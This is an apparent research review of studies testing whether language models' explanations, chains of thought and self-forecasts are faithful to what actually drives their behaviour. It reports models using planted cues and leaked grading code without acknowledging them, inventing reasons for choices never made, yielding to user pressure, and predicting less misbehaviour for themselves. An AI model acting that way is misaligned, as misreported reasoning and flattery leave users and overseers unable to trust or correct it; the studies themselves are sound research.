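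In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model might have neither shown its working nor said that it was using a clue. A model could meet this standard by showing its working, even if it misreported where the working came from. In METR's illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model accurately reports multiplying 8 by 2 before adding 7 but claims that a dream told it to do so. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they often didn't, even when the clue was complex.

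A reader may still be able to tell that something is wrong. METR gave another model, o3, the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It flagged 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 3.8 percent of the runs that didn't. That is accurate enough to be useful, but if only 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of them along with about 376 runs that didn't use one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. That prompt might also have made the models more open about using the clues, although the results changed little when METR prompted them to hide their reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that a chain of thought reveals steps a model needs, but not that it reveals a bias like the professor's opinion, which can affect an answer without any written steps.

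### Explanations of choices that were never made

Experimenters can also ask a model to explain a choice it didn't make, as psychologists did with people by swapping photographs. Wu did this with fifteen language models. Each model compared two responses, picked one and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent.

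A model in this test can find its earlier choice by rereading the conversation, so it can correct the false statement without self-knowledge. When Wu left out the earlier reasons and kept only the label of the chosen response, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models rejected the statement nearly every time, with or without the earlier reasons.

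A model that accepts the statement isn't necessarily giving a false report, either, because it states its choice again and may have changed its mind to agree with the user. In another condition, Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to abandon it, and they gave in on a median of 91.4 percent of trials. DeepSeek-V3 called one response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it for addressing the request directly after the user said DeepSeek-V3 had preferred it. That praise can't be its reason for the original choice, but it might be its reason for switching.

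Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, removed this ambiguity by asking about a choice that had never happened. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained exactly the same text up to that point, which gives a model the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. But when asked which option they had chosen, the models named one, and their answers across runs were spread over all ten.

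The models could stick to a secret choice when they had one. When the prompt told them that their choice was number 8, they assigned that option about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. After a model named an option itself, it stuck to that option about 99 percent of the time, and its explanations fitted the option. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, the models gave that reason.

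This resembles the split-brain experiments, because the experimenter knows from how the system works that the speaker lacked the information. The model may still have had a general preference for certain options, and its explanation could partly describe that preference, but it could not describe an earlier decision to pick a specific option in that run. The argument depends on the model having written nothing except "DONE". A model with a hidden chain of thought could make a real choice in it and refer to that choice later.

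### Predicting what would have changed the answer

Some explanations are easier to check because they include a prediction. For example, a model's explanation for classing a patient as high risk might be that a blood pressure of 110 would have changed its answer to low risk. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such claims by giving the altered case to the model in a new conversation. They used simplified data on incomes, house prices and heart disease, and had seven models classify every possible combination of features to find where each model's answer changed.

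Let z be the original case, z′ the altered case that the model proposes, and z\* the nearest case to which it really gives the other answer. For a proposal that does change the answer, the excess distance is

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z\*),

where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other. In an invented example, a model predicts a low income for someone aged 25 and would predict a high one from age 31. If it says it would have changed its answer at 60, it is right but overshoots by 29 years. If it says 28, it is wrong.

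Models asked only for a change almost always proposed one that worked, but the change was usually far larger than necessary. On house prices, o3 overshot by an average of 42 percent of the range of the data. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1,500,000, it proposed the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could predict that this change would work, so o3's success is little evidence of self-knowledge.

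When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the share of proposals that succeeded on the income data fell from an average of 97 percent to 36 percent. Across all three datasets, the models found the nearest case only 14.9 percent of the time. Unstable answers don't explain the failures, since 91.4 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's unsuccessful income proposals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The results show that models describe their thresholds badly, but they don't show how often models name the wrong factor. A model that says 28 when the threshold is 31 may have named the right factor and misjudged only the amount needed.

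### Explaining a mistake, and rating a state

Some of the reasons models give for their decisions sound like self-knowledge because they are self-critical. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a man of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Lee then told the models who had written each answer and asked them to explain their guesses.

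DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. But when it saw the texts without any background information, it matched only 23 percent of them correctly, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88 percent. Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent right and referred to stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgment.

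DeepSeek V4 also had more mistakes to explain, and its diagnosis may well have been correct. If it treats formal writing as a sign of age, its report that it relied on a stereotype is faithful, however poor its guesses are. But anyone who saw the guesses and the true ages could have said the same, so the report isn't evidence of privileged access. A direct test would be to rewrite the teenager's answer informally and check whether the model's guess changes. Three texts on one topic are too few to show much about how models judge writers in general.

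A model can also report a state, such as strain, instead of a reason. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around the model changes. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and they rated their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They also had a tool described as a way to reset their processing state when they noticed strain. The tool did nothing, but their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points between using it and their next action. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in every model.

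Some of that drop may be regression to the mean. The models chose when to use the tool, and its description encouraged them to use it when their ratings were high, so the next rating would tend to be lower anyway. But regression to the mean can't easily explain why ratings over whole sessions were also lower with this tool than with the neutral one. The description seems to have affected the ratings, although there were only ten sessions per model with each tool.

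People who take a sugar pill and report less pain may really feel less pain. Similarly, according to the study, the description itself may have changed some internal state that the ratings accurately reflect. Either way, a user could not conclude from a lower rating that the task was going any better.

### How newer models do

Anthropic wrote in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that its recent models had largely stopped using planted cues, which left it without a good test of faithfulness. In the rerun on thirty models, however, all ten Claude models still switched to cued answers. The newer ones did so less often than the older ones, especially when the cue was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely followed a user's opinion but often followed leaked grading code. When a small square marked a wrong option, it followed the mark on 24 percent of the questions.

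The GPT-5.6 models were among those that most often followed wrong cues, and they rarely acknowledged doing so, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. But OpenAI and Google show only a summary of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newest models. A summary may leave out a cue that the model mentioned, so acknowledgment rates based on summaries aren't comparable with those of older models that show their full reasoning. The drop in faithfulness from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 is more informative because both figures come from summaries, though OpenAI may have changed how it writes the summaries.

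A person designed these experiments, and an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. The designer was about 85 percent confident that the basic conclusions were right.

### What a transcript leaves open

A cue experiment can show what changed an answer, but it can't show whether that cause also shaped the explanation, as with the lender's postcode. When R1 defended the court-appointed guardian, it could have written the best case for B, as it might for anyone who had picked B. Alternatively, the grading code could have led it to choose arguments that would make B look like its own conclusion.

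Researchers could learn a little more by collecting the model's explanations from runs in which it chose B without a cue. If the explanations from cued runs differed consistently from these, the cue must have influenced what the model wrote, directly or through its earlier reasoning. If they didn't differ, the model might have lacked the information when it wrote the explanation, or had it and not used it. To distinguish those possibilities, researchers would have to examine and change the values inside the network while it writes.

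## Tests of whether a model's self-description predicts its own behaviour

Researchers can also test a model's self-description by checking whether it helps people predict what the model does in new cases. If the description contains information about the model's behaviour, people who have it should predict that behaviour better than people who don't. This test doesn't require planting a cue or looking inside the network.

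To show privileged access, a model's account of itself has to predict its behaviour better than an outsider's account does. A correct prediction isn't enough, because an outsider might have predicted the same thing, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did. Researchers disagree about whether models meet this standard, partly because they have compared them with different outsiders.

### Predicting the second letter of an answer

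Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should say "u". They asked for a property because a model could give the answer itself by responding to the inner prompt (here, the request to complete the phrase) and ignoring the rest of the question. The models had to reply without written reasoning, and the experimenters checked each prediction by giving the model the inner prompt in a separate conversation.

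Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. They also trained other models to predict that behaviour from the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8 percent of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. General ability therefore can't explain the models' advantage in predicting themselves. More data probably wouldn't have removed that advantage, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

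In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without training it on any new predictions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. This suggests that its predictions did not rely only on memorised information about itself.

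Binder and colleagues suggest that the models used *self-simulation*, in which the network works out its answer in some layers and extracts a property of it, such as the second letter, in later ones. A single forward pass can't hold a whole story, which would explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a response.

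By simulating itself, a model would learn what it would answer, but not necessarily why. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on a question closer to reasons, which was whether Llama would give in to pressure from the user, such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this with 74.5 percent accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5 percent.

### Near-copies as outsiders

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models behave differently, rather than because Llama had access to its own internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and tested it on 21 open models. Some pairs differed only in their initial random weights. If a model has privileged access, its reports should match its own behaviour better than they match a near-copy's.

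Song and colleagues chose grammar because a model's preferences there can be measured directly. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ by one word, the model's preference is

Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. The experimenters then asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated a similar difference, Meta, from the probabilities of its two possible answers. A model that consults its own preferences should have a Meta that correlates more strongly with its own Direct than with a near-copy's.

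They found no such advantage. Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but a model predicted itself no better than this similarity would explain. The result was the same when models chose which of two words should come next, even in random strings of words, where there is no right answer for the models to agree on. The models could understand the grammar questions, since all of them answered more accurately than chance.

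This conflicts less with Binder and colleagues' result than it seems to, because their models also showed little self-knowledge before training, and Song and colleagues did no training. Song and colleagues' correlations between Meta and Direct were also never above 0.25, even within one model, so a small advantage could have been hard to see. They acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that they do, using a new benchmark meant to separate self-modelling from what an outsider could infer. It finds that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies without special training, though their performance doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

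The outsider can be a simple classifier instead of a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B saw sentences with labels derived from its own internal values and then predicted the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier did at least as well using only the initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, which weakens the evidence that the model succeeded by introspection. When Singh and colleagues used an internal value that no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. This second control is harder to interpret, because a model might have access to its internal values and still be unable to tell which one the labels came from.

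Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal states without describing them. They think Binder and colleagues' result could be similar, since a model that simulates its own answer uses information outsiders lack without representing anything about its own states.

### How much an explanation helps an observer

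*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. The observer, another language model, sees this patient, the model's answer, and a second patient who differs in one or two features. The observer then predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

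If the observer's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

In an invented example, an explanation raises an observer's accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour from 70 to 80 percent. The observer made 30 errors in 100 predictions and now makes 20, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or a third. Going from 90 to 93.3 percent would also be a gain of a third. These figures are net, so the explanation in the first example might have corrected 15 wrong predictions and made 5 right ones wrong.

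Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. They took the second case in each pair from real data, whereas earlier researchers had often created it by editing the first, which can produce impossible patients. Models sometimes explained before answering and sometimes after. Averaged over five observers, the gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Using the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

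Part of the remaining error comes from models answering the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent. The gain from the explanations was 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, made predictions worse by leading all five observers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

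To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families they tested, the model's own explanation helped observers more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The advantage was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, which write no hidden reasoning, so their advantage can't have come from written reasoning that the other explainers hadn't seen.

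The advantage is consistent but small. The substitute explanations provided between 88 and 95 percent of the gain. If observers start at 70 percent accuracy, an advantage of 4.3 points means about 1.3 more correct predictions in 100. Song and colleagues' objection also applies, because the substitutes deliberately came from different model families and a near-copy might have done just as well. Each substitute also explained the other model's own answer. Explanations from a model that had studied the first model's past decisions and tried to explain them would have been a harder test.

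An unfaithful explanation can still help an observer predict a model's behaviour. Suppose a model says a patient is a borderline case because of her age, when its answer actually depended on her cholesterol. An observer who reads "borderline" will still rightly expect a small change to flip the answer.

### Asking a model about itself and about AI in general

Across nine evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast how often they would misbehave. In one, the model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer in a given school subject when the user pushed back. Others covered demographic bias, lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in a scoring system and breaking rules while working as an agent. For each evaluation, they correlated a model's forecasts with its measured rates to test whether it could tell which situations made it misbehave more often.

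They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". For another comparison, they averaged the other models' forecasts of their own behaviour and used the average to predict the first model's behaviour.

| What the models saw | Forecasts about itself | Forecasts about AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
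| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The 0.35 may be higher partly because averaging several models' forecasts removes some noise. But when Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's forecasts with every model's behaviour separately, the forecasts fitted its own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than the others' (0.25). Models also made poor use of their own records. When they saw their measured rates in other situations, their forecasts correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model that saw the same records.

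The correlation of 0.04 is low partly because some models predicted that they would misbehave 0 percent of the time in every situation. A constant prediction can't rank situations, so it counts as zero correlation. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, models that were given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it wouldn't do something harmful is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

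A model may also have little to know about itself if all models behave alike. In an evaluation of which subjects a model finds hard, Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model, compared with up to about 97 percent in the evaluations of agents following company policies. On the two policy evaluations, models that saw the questions did better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. The models also saw only the start of each agent task, and even a system with perfect access to its current state might struggle to forecast a long interaction.

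When a model was given the exact questions, its forecasts still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after controlling for how the other models behaved. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar caution that some of the correlation could come from reading the questions carefully, which an outsider could do too.

### How far the two results conflict

The two studies largely measure different things. Mayne and colleagues' models explained a decision about one case, and observers predicted the model's decision in a similar case. Blandfort and Pawar's models forecast rates over many cases without having decided any of them. A model could correctly report that cholesterol mattered in its decision about one patient and still fail to predict how often it gives in to users about history. The scales also differ, so a gain of 36.5 percent can't be compared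 with a correlation of 0.24.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the second task may be harder because a rate over hundreds of prompts isn't represented in any single forward pass and exists only as a pattern in the policy's behaviour. In contrast, a network can compute its answer to one prompt in a single pass, and another part of the network might then use that answer.

Subject matter may explain more of the difference. Mayne and colleagues found an average gain of 42.8 percent on diabetes but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas. Many of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations concern conduct that models have learned to criticise. This may lead models to describe their own conduct too favourably, but it should not have a comparable effect on their accounts of how they diagnose diabetes.

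One study found that a model's own account has a small advantage, while the other found almost none. But both found that other models can supply most of the useful information. Repeating both experiments with near-copies of the model as the other models would help show whether the rest comes from privileged access or only from similarity.

### Training a model to explain itself

Since models describe themselves poorly without training for it, several groups have tried to teach them. Li and colleagues trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model. The first was what a particular pattern of internal values responds to. If a pattern is strong for Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good answer is "city names". The second was what would happen to the target's completion of "Paris is the capital of" if an experimenter replaced some of its internal values with values recorded from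 "Rome is the capital of". The third was whether removing a hint would change the target's answer to a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues obtained the correct answers to all three kinds of question by running experiments on the target.

They then trained a copy of the target and other models on these answers. For the second and third kinds of question, an answer counted as correct only if it said both whether the output would change and what the new output would be. These are the percentages of correct answers when Qwen3-8B was the target:

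| Explainer | Replacing internal values | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The target for the descriptions of internal patterns was Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored how well each description matched a reference description. The trained copy scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74 at best. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 77. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their internal values resembled the target's. This looks like the effect of similarity that Song and colleagues described. An explainer that receives another network's internal values as input can use them more easily if its own values are organised in the same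 way.

The copy's large advantage on hints could come from self-simulation. Whether removing a hint changes an answer depends on how the model would have answered without it, and a copy can determine this by answering the question without the hint. Its prediction of the hint's effect would then be correct even if it had no information about how the hint worked.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that earlier training with planted hints generalised only narrowly, such as from one hint format to another. They instead searched real conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and gave the output range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed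 the parameters "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether edits like this one would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases and on questions about hints, which were not part of the training. The researchers don't claim that the models did this through privileged access. The training might only have taught them what tends to sway language models in general, which could also make their self-descriptions more informative. Training the models to give full explanations in their own words had weaker and more mixed effects.

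### Training that changes the behaviour it describes

Li and colleagues trained the explainer and left the target unchanged. This keeps the correct answers fixed, but the explainer then describes the original model rather than itself after training. Blandfort and Pawar met this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions were partly out of date. The improvements also didn't carry over well to other behaviours, or from questions about individual prompts to questions about rates.

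An invented example shows what might happen if developers repeat the training. A model gives in to users 40 percent of the time but says it never does. Let b(s) be the percentage of the time it gives in after learning to report a rate of s percent, and suppose that

b(s) = 10 + s/2.

If developers teach the model to report that it gives in 40 percent of the time, it gives in 30 percent of the time. If they then teach it to report 30 percent, it gives in 25 percent of the time, and after further rounds both figures approach 20 percent, where the report is correct. Half of the original gap of 40 percentage points closes because the reported rate rises from 0 to 20 percent, and the other half because the actual rate falls from 40 to 20 percent. Real training might not converge like this. If the actual rate changed by more than one point for each point of change in the reported rate, every round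 would make the mismatch larger.

*Position* proposes training for agreement directly. Let φ be 0 when a model's description fits its behaviour and −1 when it does not. One version of the proposal adjusts the weights θ to maximise

L(θ) + λE[φ],

where L rewards ordinary good performance, E[φ] is the average agreement and λ sets how much agreement counts. The proposal also covers rules. A network might predict the positions of planets accurately without stating any law of motion, and developers could then reward it for writing a rule that reproduces its predictions. The rule would have to be simpler than the network to be of any use.

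The score φ is the same whether the description changed or the behaviour did, so *Position* distinguishes *self-description*, which changes what a model says about itself to fit what it does, from *self-alignment*, which changes what it does to fit what it says. In the example of the invented lender, the model would learn to say "postcode" under self-description and to decide by income under self-alignment. The lender might well prefer self-alignment, but that wouldn't make the explanations given to earlier applicants true or show that the model had ever known why it rejected those applicants.

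Agreement between a model's self-description and its behaviour can also be useless or harmful. A model that refuses every request and says so is perfectly consistent. *Position* acknowledges this kind of failure and includes the term L partly to prevent it. It also cites Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can entrench misalignment, including a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

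To find out whether the model's descriptions or its behaviour changed, developers would need to measure both before and after training, on new cases where the old description doesn't match the old behaviour. For the lender's model, those would be applications where income and postcode favour different decisions.

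## Agents and driving models whose actions depart from their stated reasoning

A model can describe a method correctly and still fail to carry it out, like Ryle's chess pupil, who recited every maxim but played badly. Researchers who study *agents*, systems that take a series of actions and receive the results, often call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a simple case of models failing to apply concepts they could explain. They asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed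 a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

Exams can ask for definitions because people who define a concept correctly can usually apply it. A definition may appear many times in a language model's training text, so the model can reproduce it without using it for anything else. These results don't show whether GPT-4o used its definition while completing the poem. A better test would make the model apply the method in writing immediately before each choice.

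### Computing the best choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a game named after slot machines. The player sees several buttons, each of which pays random rewards around its own unknown average, and tries to collect as much as possible. Someone who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one. The upper-confidence-bound method deals with this by giving each button the score

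U = r + √(2 ln t / n),

where r is the button's average reward so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term is large for buttons the player has rarely pressed, and it is infinite for a button the player has never pressed.

Suppose a player has pressed red eight times for an average of 0.9, green twice for an average of 0.4, and blue never. Then t is 10 and 2 ln t is about 4.61. Red scores 0.9 + √(4.61/8) = 1.66 and green scores 0.4 + √(4.61/2) = 1.92. Blue's score is infinite, so the player should press blue.

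Google's Gemma2 27B played 64 of these games for 50 rounds each. In every round it had to write down the method, calculate the scores and choose a button. Schmied and colleagues measured "knowing" by whether the button with the highest calculated score was the right one. For "doing", they called a choice optimal if the button had the highest true score, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried. In the example, blue would be optimal and green greedy.

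The model's calculations were correct in 87 percent of rounds. After a correct calculation, it made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time (64 percent according to the paper's introduction) and the optimal choice only 21 percent. By these definitions, a choice can count as greedy only while some button is untried, because once all have been tried, the best button tried is also the best overall. The gap between correct calculations and optimal choices is therefore mostly a failure to try new buttons.

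The paper gives an example of these failures. After eleven rounds, the model had pressed only blue and green. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it. It also miscalculated the scores for blue and green as 1.17 and 1.47, when the formula gives 1.58 and 1.75 for the averages it had worked out. The grading allows such errors if the right button gets the highest score.

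In this case the action matched the conclusion in the final sentence of the reasoning, but that conclusion contradicted the scores the model had just written. Someone who read only the scores would have predicted an untried button rather than green. Whether the action departed from the report therefore depends on whether we treat the scores or the conclusion as the report.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller models, Gemma2 2B and 9B, on the rewards they earned after writing their own reasoning. After training, both models earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. With an extra reward for pressing an untried button, the share rose from about 50 to 70 percent. Schmied and colleagues say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the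 only scores they give for knowing and doing come from the larger 27B model before this kind of training. Their results show that the trained models explored more, which is only indirect evidence that the models acted on their calculations more often.

After being trained to imitate a player that used the upper-confidence-bound method, the 2B model did about as well as that player, whether or not its training examples included the written calculations. So the model could learn to play well without learning to write out the method.

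### Diagnosing a problem and ordering the wrong amount

In longer tasks, an agent may fail because it misreads the situation or because it responds badly to a situation it has read correctly, and the final score doesn't distinguish between these causes. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation to separate them. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden processes, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, affect its costs, and it sees only indirect signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week it must place an order and write down its reasons.

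Deb and Krishnan compared each agent with two simple programs. One, the floor, tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores all the signs. The other, the reference, works out the probability of each hidden state from the signs and picks the action that does best across about 200 simulated futures. Reference programs in some earlier tests had used information that the agent never received, so an agent could fall short of them just by not knowing enough. This one gets only the agent's weekly observations. If C is the total cost, the agent's skill score is

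skill = (C of floor − C of agent) / (C of floor − C of reference).

In one simulated half-year, costs were $9,101 for the floor, $6,932 for the reference and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 of a possible $2,169, which gives it a skill of 0.26. An agent that costs more than the floor has negative skill.

Four models each played 50 of these half-years. Another language model read their weekly reasons and judged which problems they named. In the table, a stockout is a week when the agent had too little stock to meet demand.

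| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill | Stockouts in problem weeks it diagnosed | Stockouts in problem weeks it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models identified most problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse than a program that ignored the signs. The stockout columns are harder to interpret. Agents ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had diagnosed the problem correctly, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. A stockout can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. An agent can also avoid stockouts by overspending, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did when it responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when 117 were already on the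 way and demand was about 20 a week.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie mainly in acting, not perceiving. The skill scores support this, but an agent needs to know much more than which problem it faces to choose a good response. The reference uses, for example, the 85 percent chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, whereas the models had only a description of the world in words, so some of the shortfall may come from not knowing how long problems last. The detection rate also ignores false alarms, so an agent that reported all six problems every week would score 100 percent. False alarms don't seem to explain Claude Sonnet 5's worst results, since about nine in ten of its expensive air shipments in those runs coincided with a real disruption. Each model played each half-year only once, so the individual scores are less reliable than the averages.

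In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed port congestion. Weeks later, it had no stock but ordered nothing, explaining that 104 units were already in transit. Those units were held up by the same congestion. As with Gemma's choice of green, the action fitted the stated reason, but the reason left out the model's own earlier conclusion.

### Estimating what an agent has worked out

An agent may have information that it leaves out of its writing, so Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated an agent's information from the network's activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved around a small text grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Simple classifiers estimated from its activations its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. A separate statistical model inferred from the agent's choices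 how much it valued each state.

Let g be the value of a state, and T(s, a) the state that move a leads to from state s. The belief-action gap for a move a is

R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where the maximum is over all possible moves a′, and E averages over the states the agent might be in, according to the classifiers. In an invented example, the classifiers give an 80 percent chance that the agent is on square A and 20 percent that it is on square B. Moving up leads to a state worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so its average value is 1.6. Moving left leads to a state worth 1 from either square. If the agent moves left, the gap is 0.6.

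Okcu and colleagues found an average gap of 0.467 over 3,194 decisions when they made the model act without reasoning, and 0.268 when it reasoned first. They conclude that reasoning made its actions more consistent with its information. But the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new choices before reasoning and 45 percent afterwards (guessing among four moves would get 25 percent). The larger gap before reasoning may partly reflect a poor estimate of the model's values. The classifiers also located the agent less precisely after reasoning. Spreading the probability over more squares tends to bring the average values of the four moves closer together, which would shrink the gap even if the agent chose no better.

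This gap is between actions and internal information, not between actions and reports. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model separately about its surroundings, and they describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but had chosen to move that way. Three selected cases can't show how often this happens. The model might also have worked out that the way was blocked only when asked.

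Researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to see when it had settled on one. In the median case, it had settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the text announced a choice, the model had nearly always settled on it already, typically about 500 tokens earlier, so the announcement usually came too late to be the cause. The reasoning still affected the action, because when the researchers copied in part of the reasoning from another decision, the forced choice followed the copied text.

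### Overwriting what a driving model plans to do

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images into movements for a car or robot. Many of these models first output reasoning, such as "nudge left due to the stopped truck", which developers present as an explanation of what the vehicle does. This explanation is easier to check than most because one can compare the manoeuvre it names with the *trajectory* the model then outputs, which is the series of positions it plans for the car.

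Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe what it would take for a driving model's written reasoning to control the car. Suppose the model writes that it will keep its lane. An experimenter replaces this with "turn right", leaves the camera images unchanged, and lets the model continue. If the written manoeuvre determines the action, the trajectory must turn right. If the car keeps its lane instead, the images must be affecting the trajectory without going through the text.

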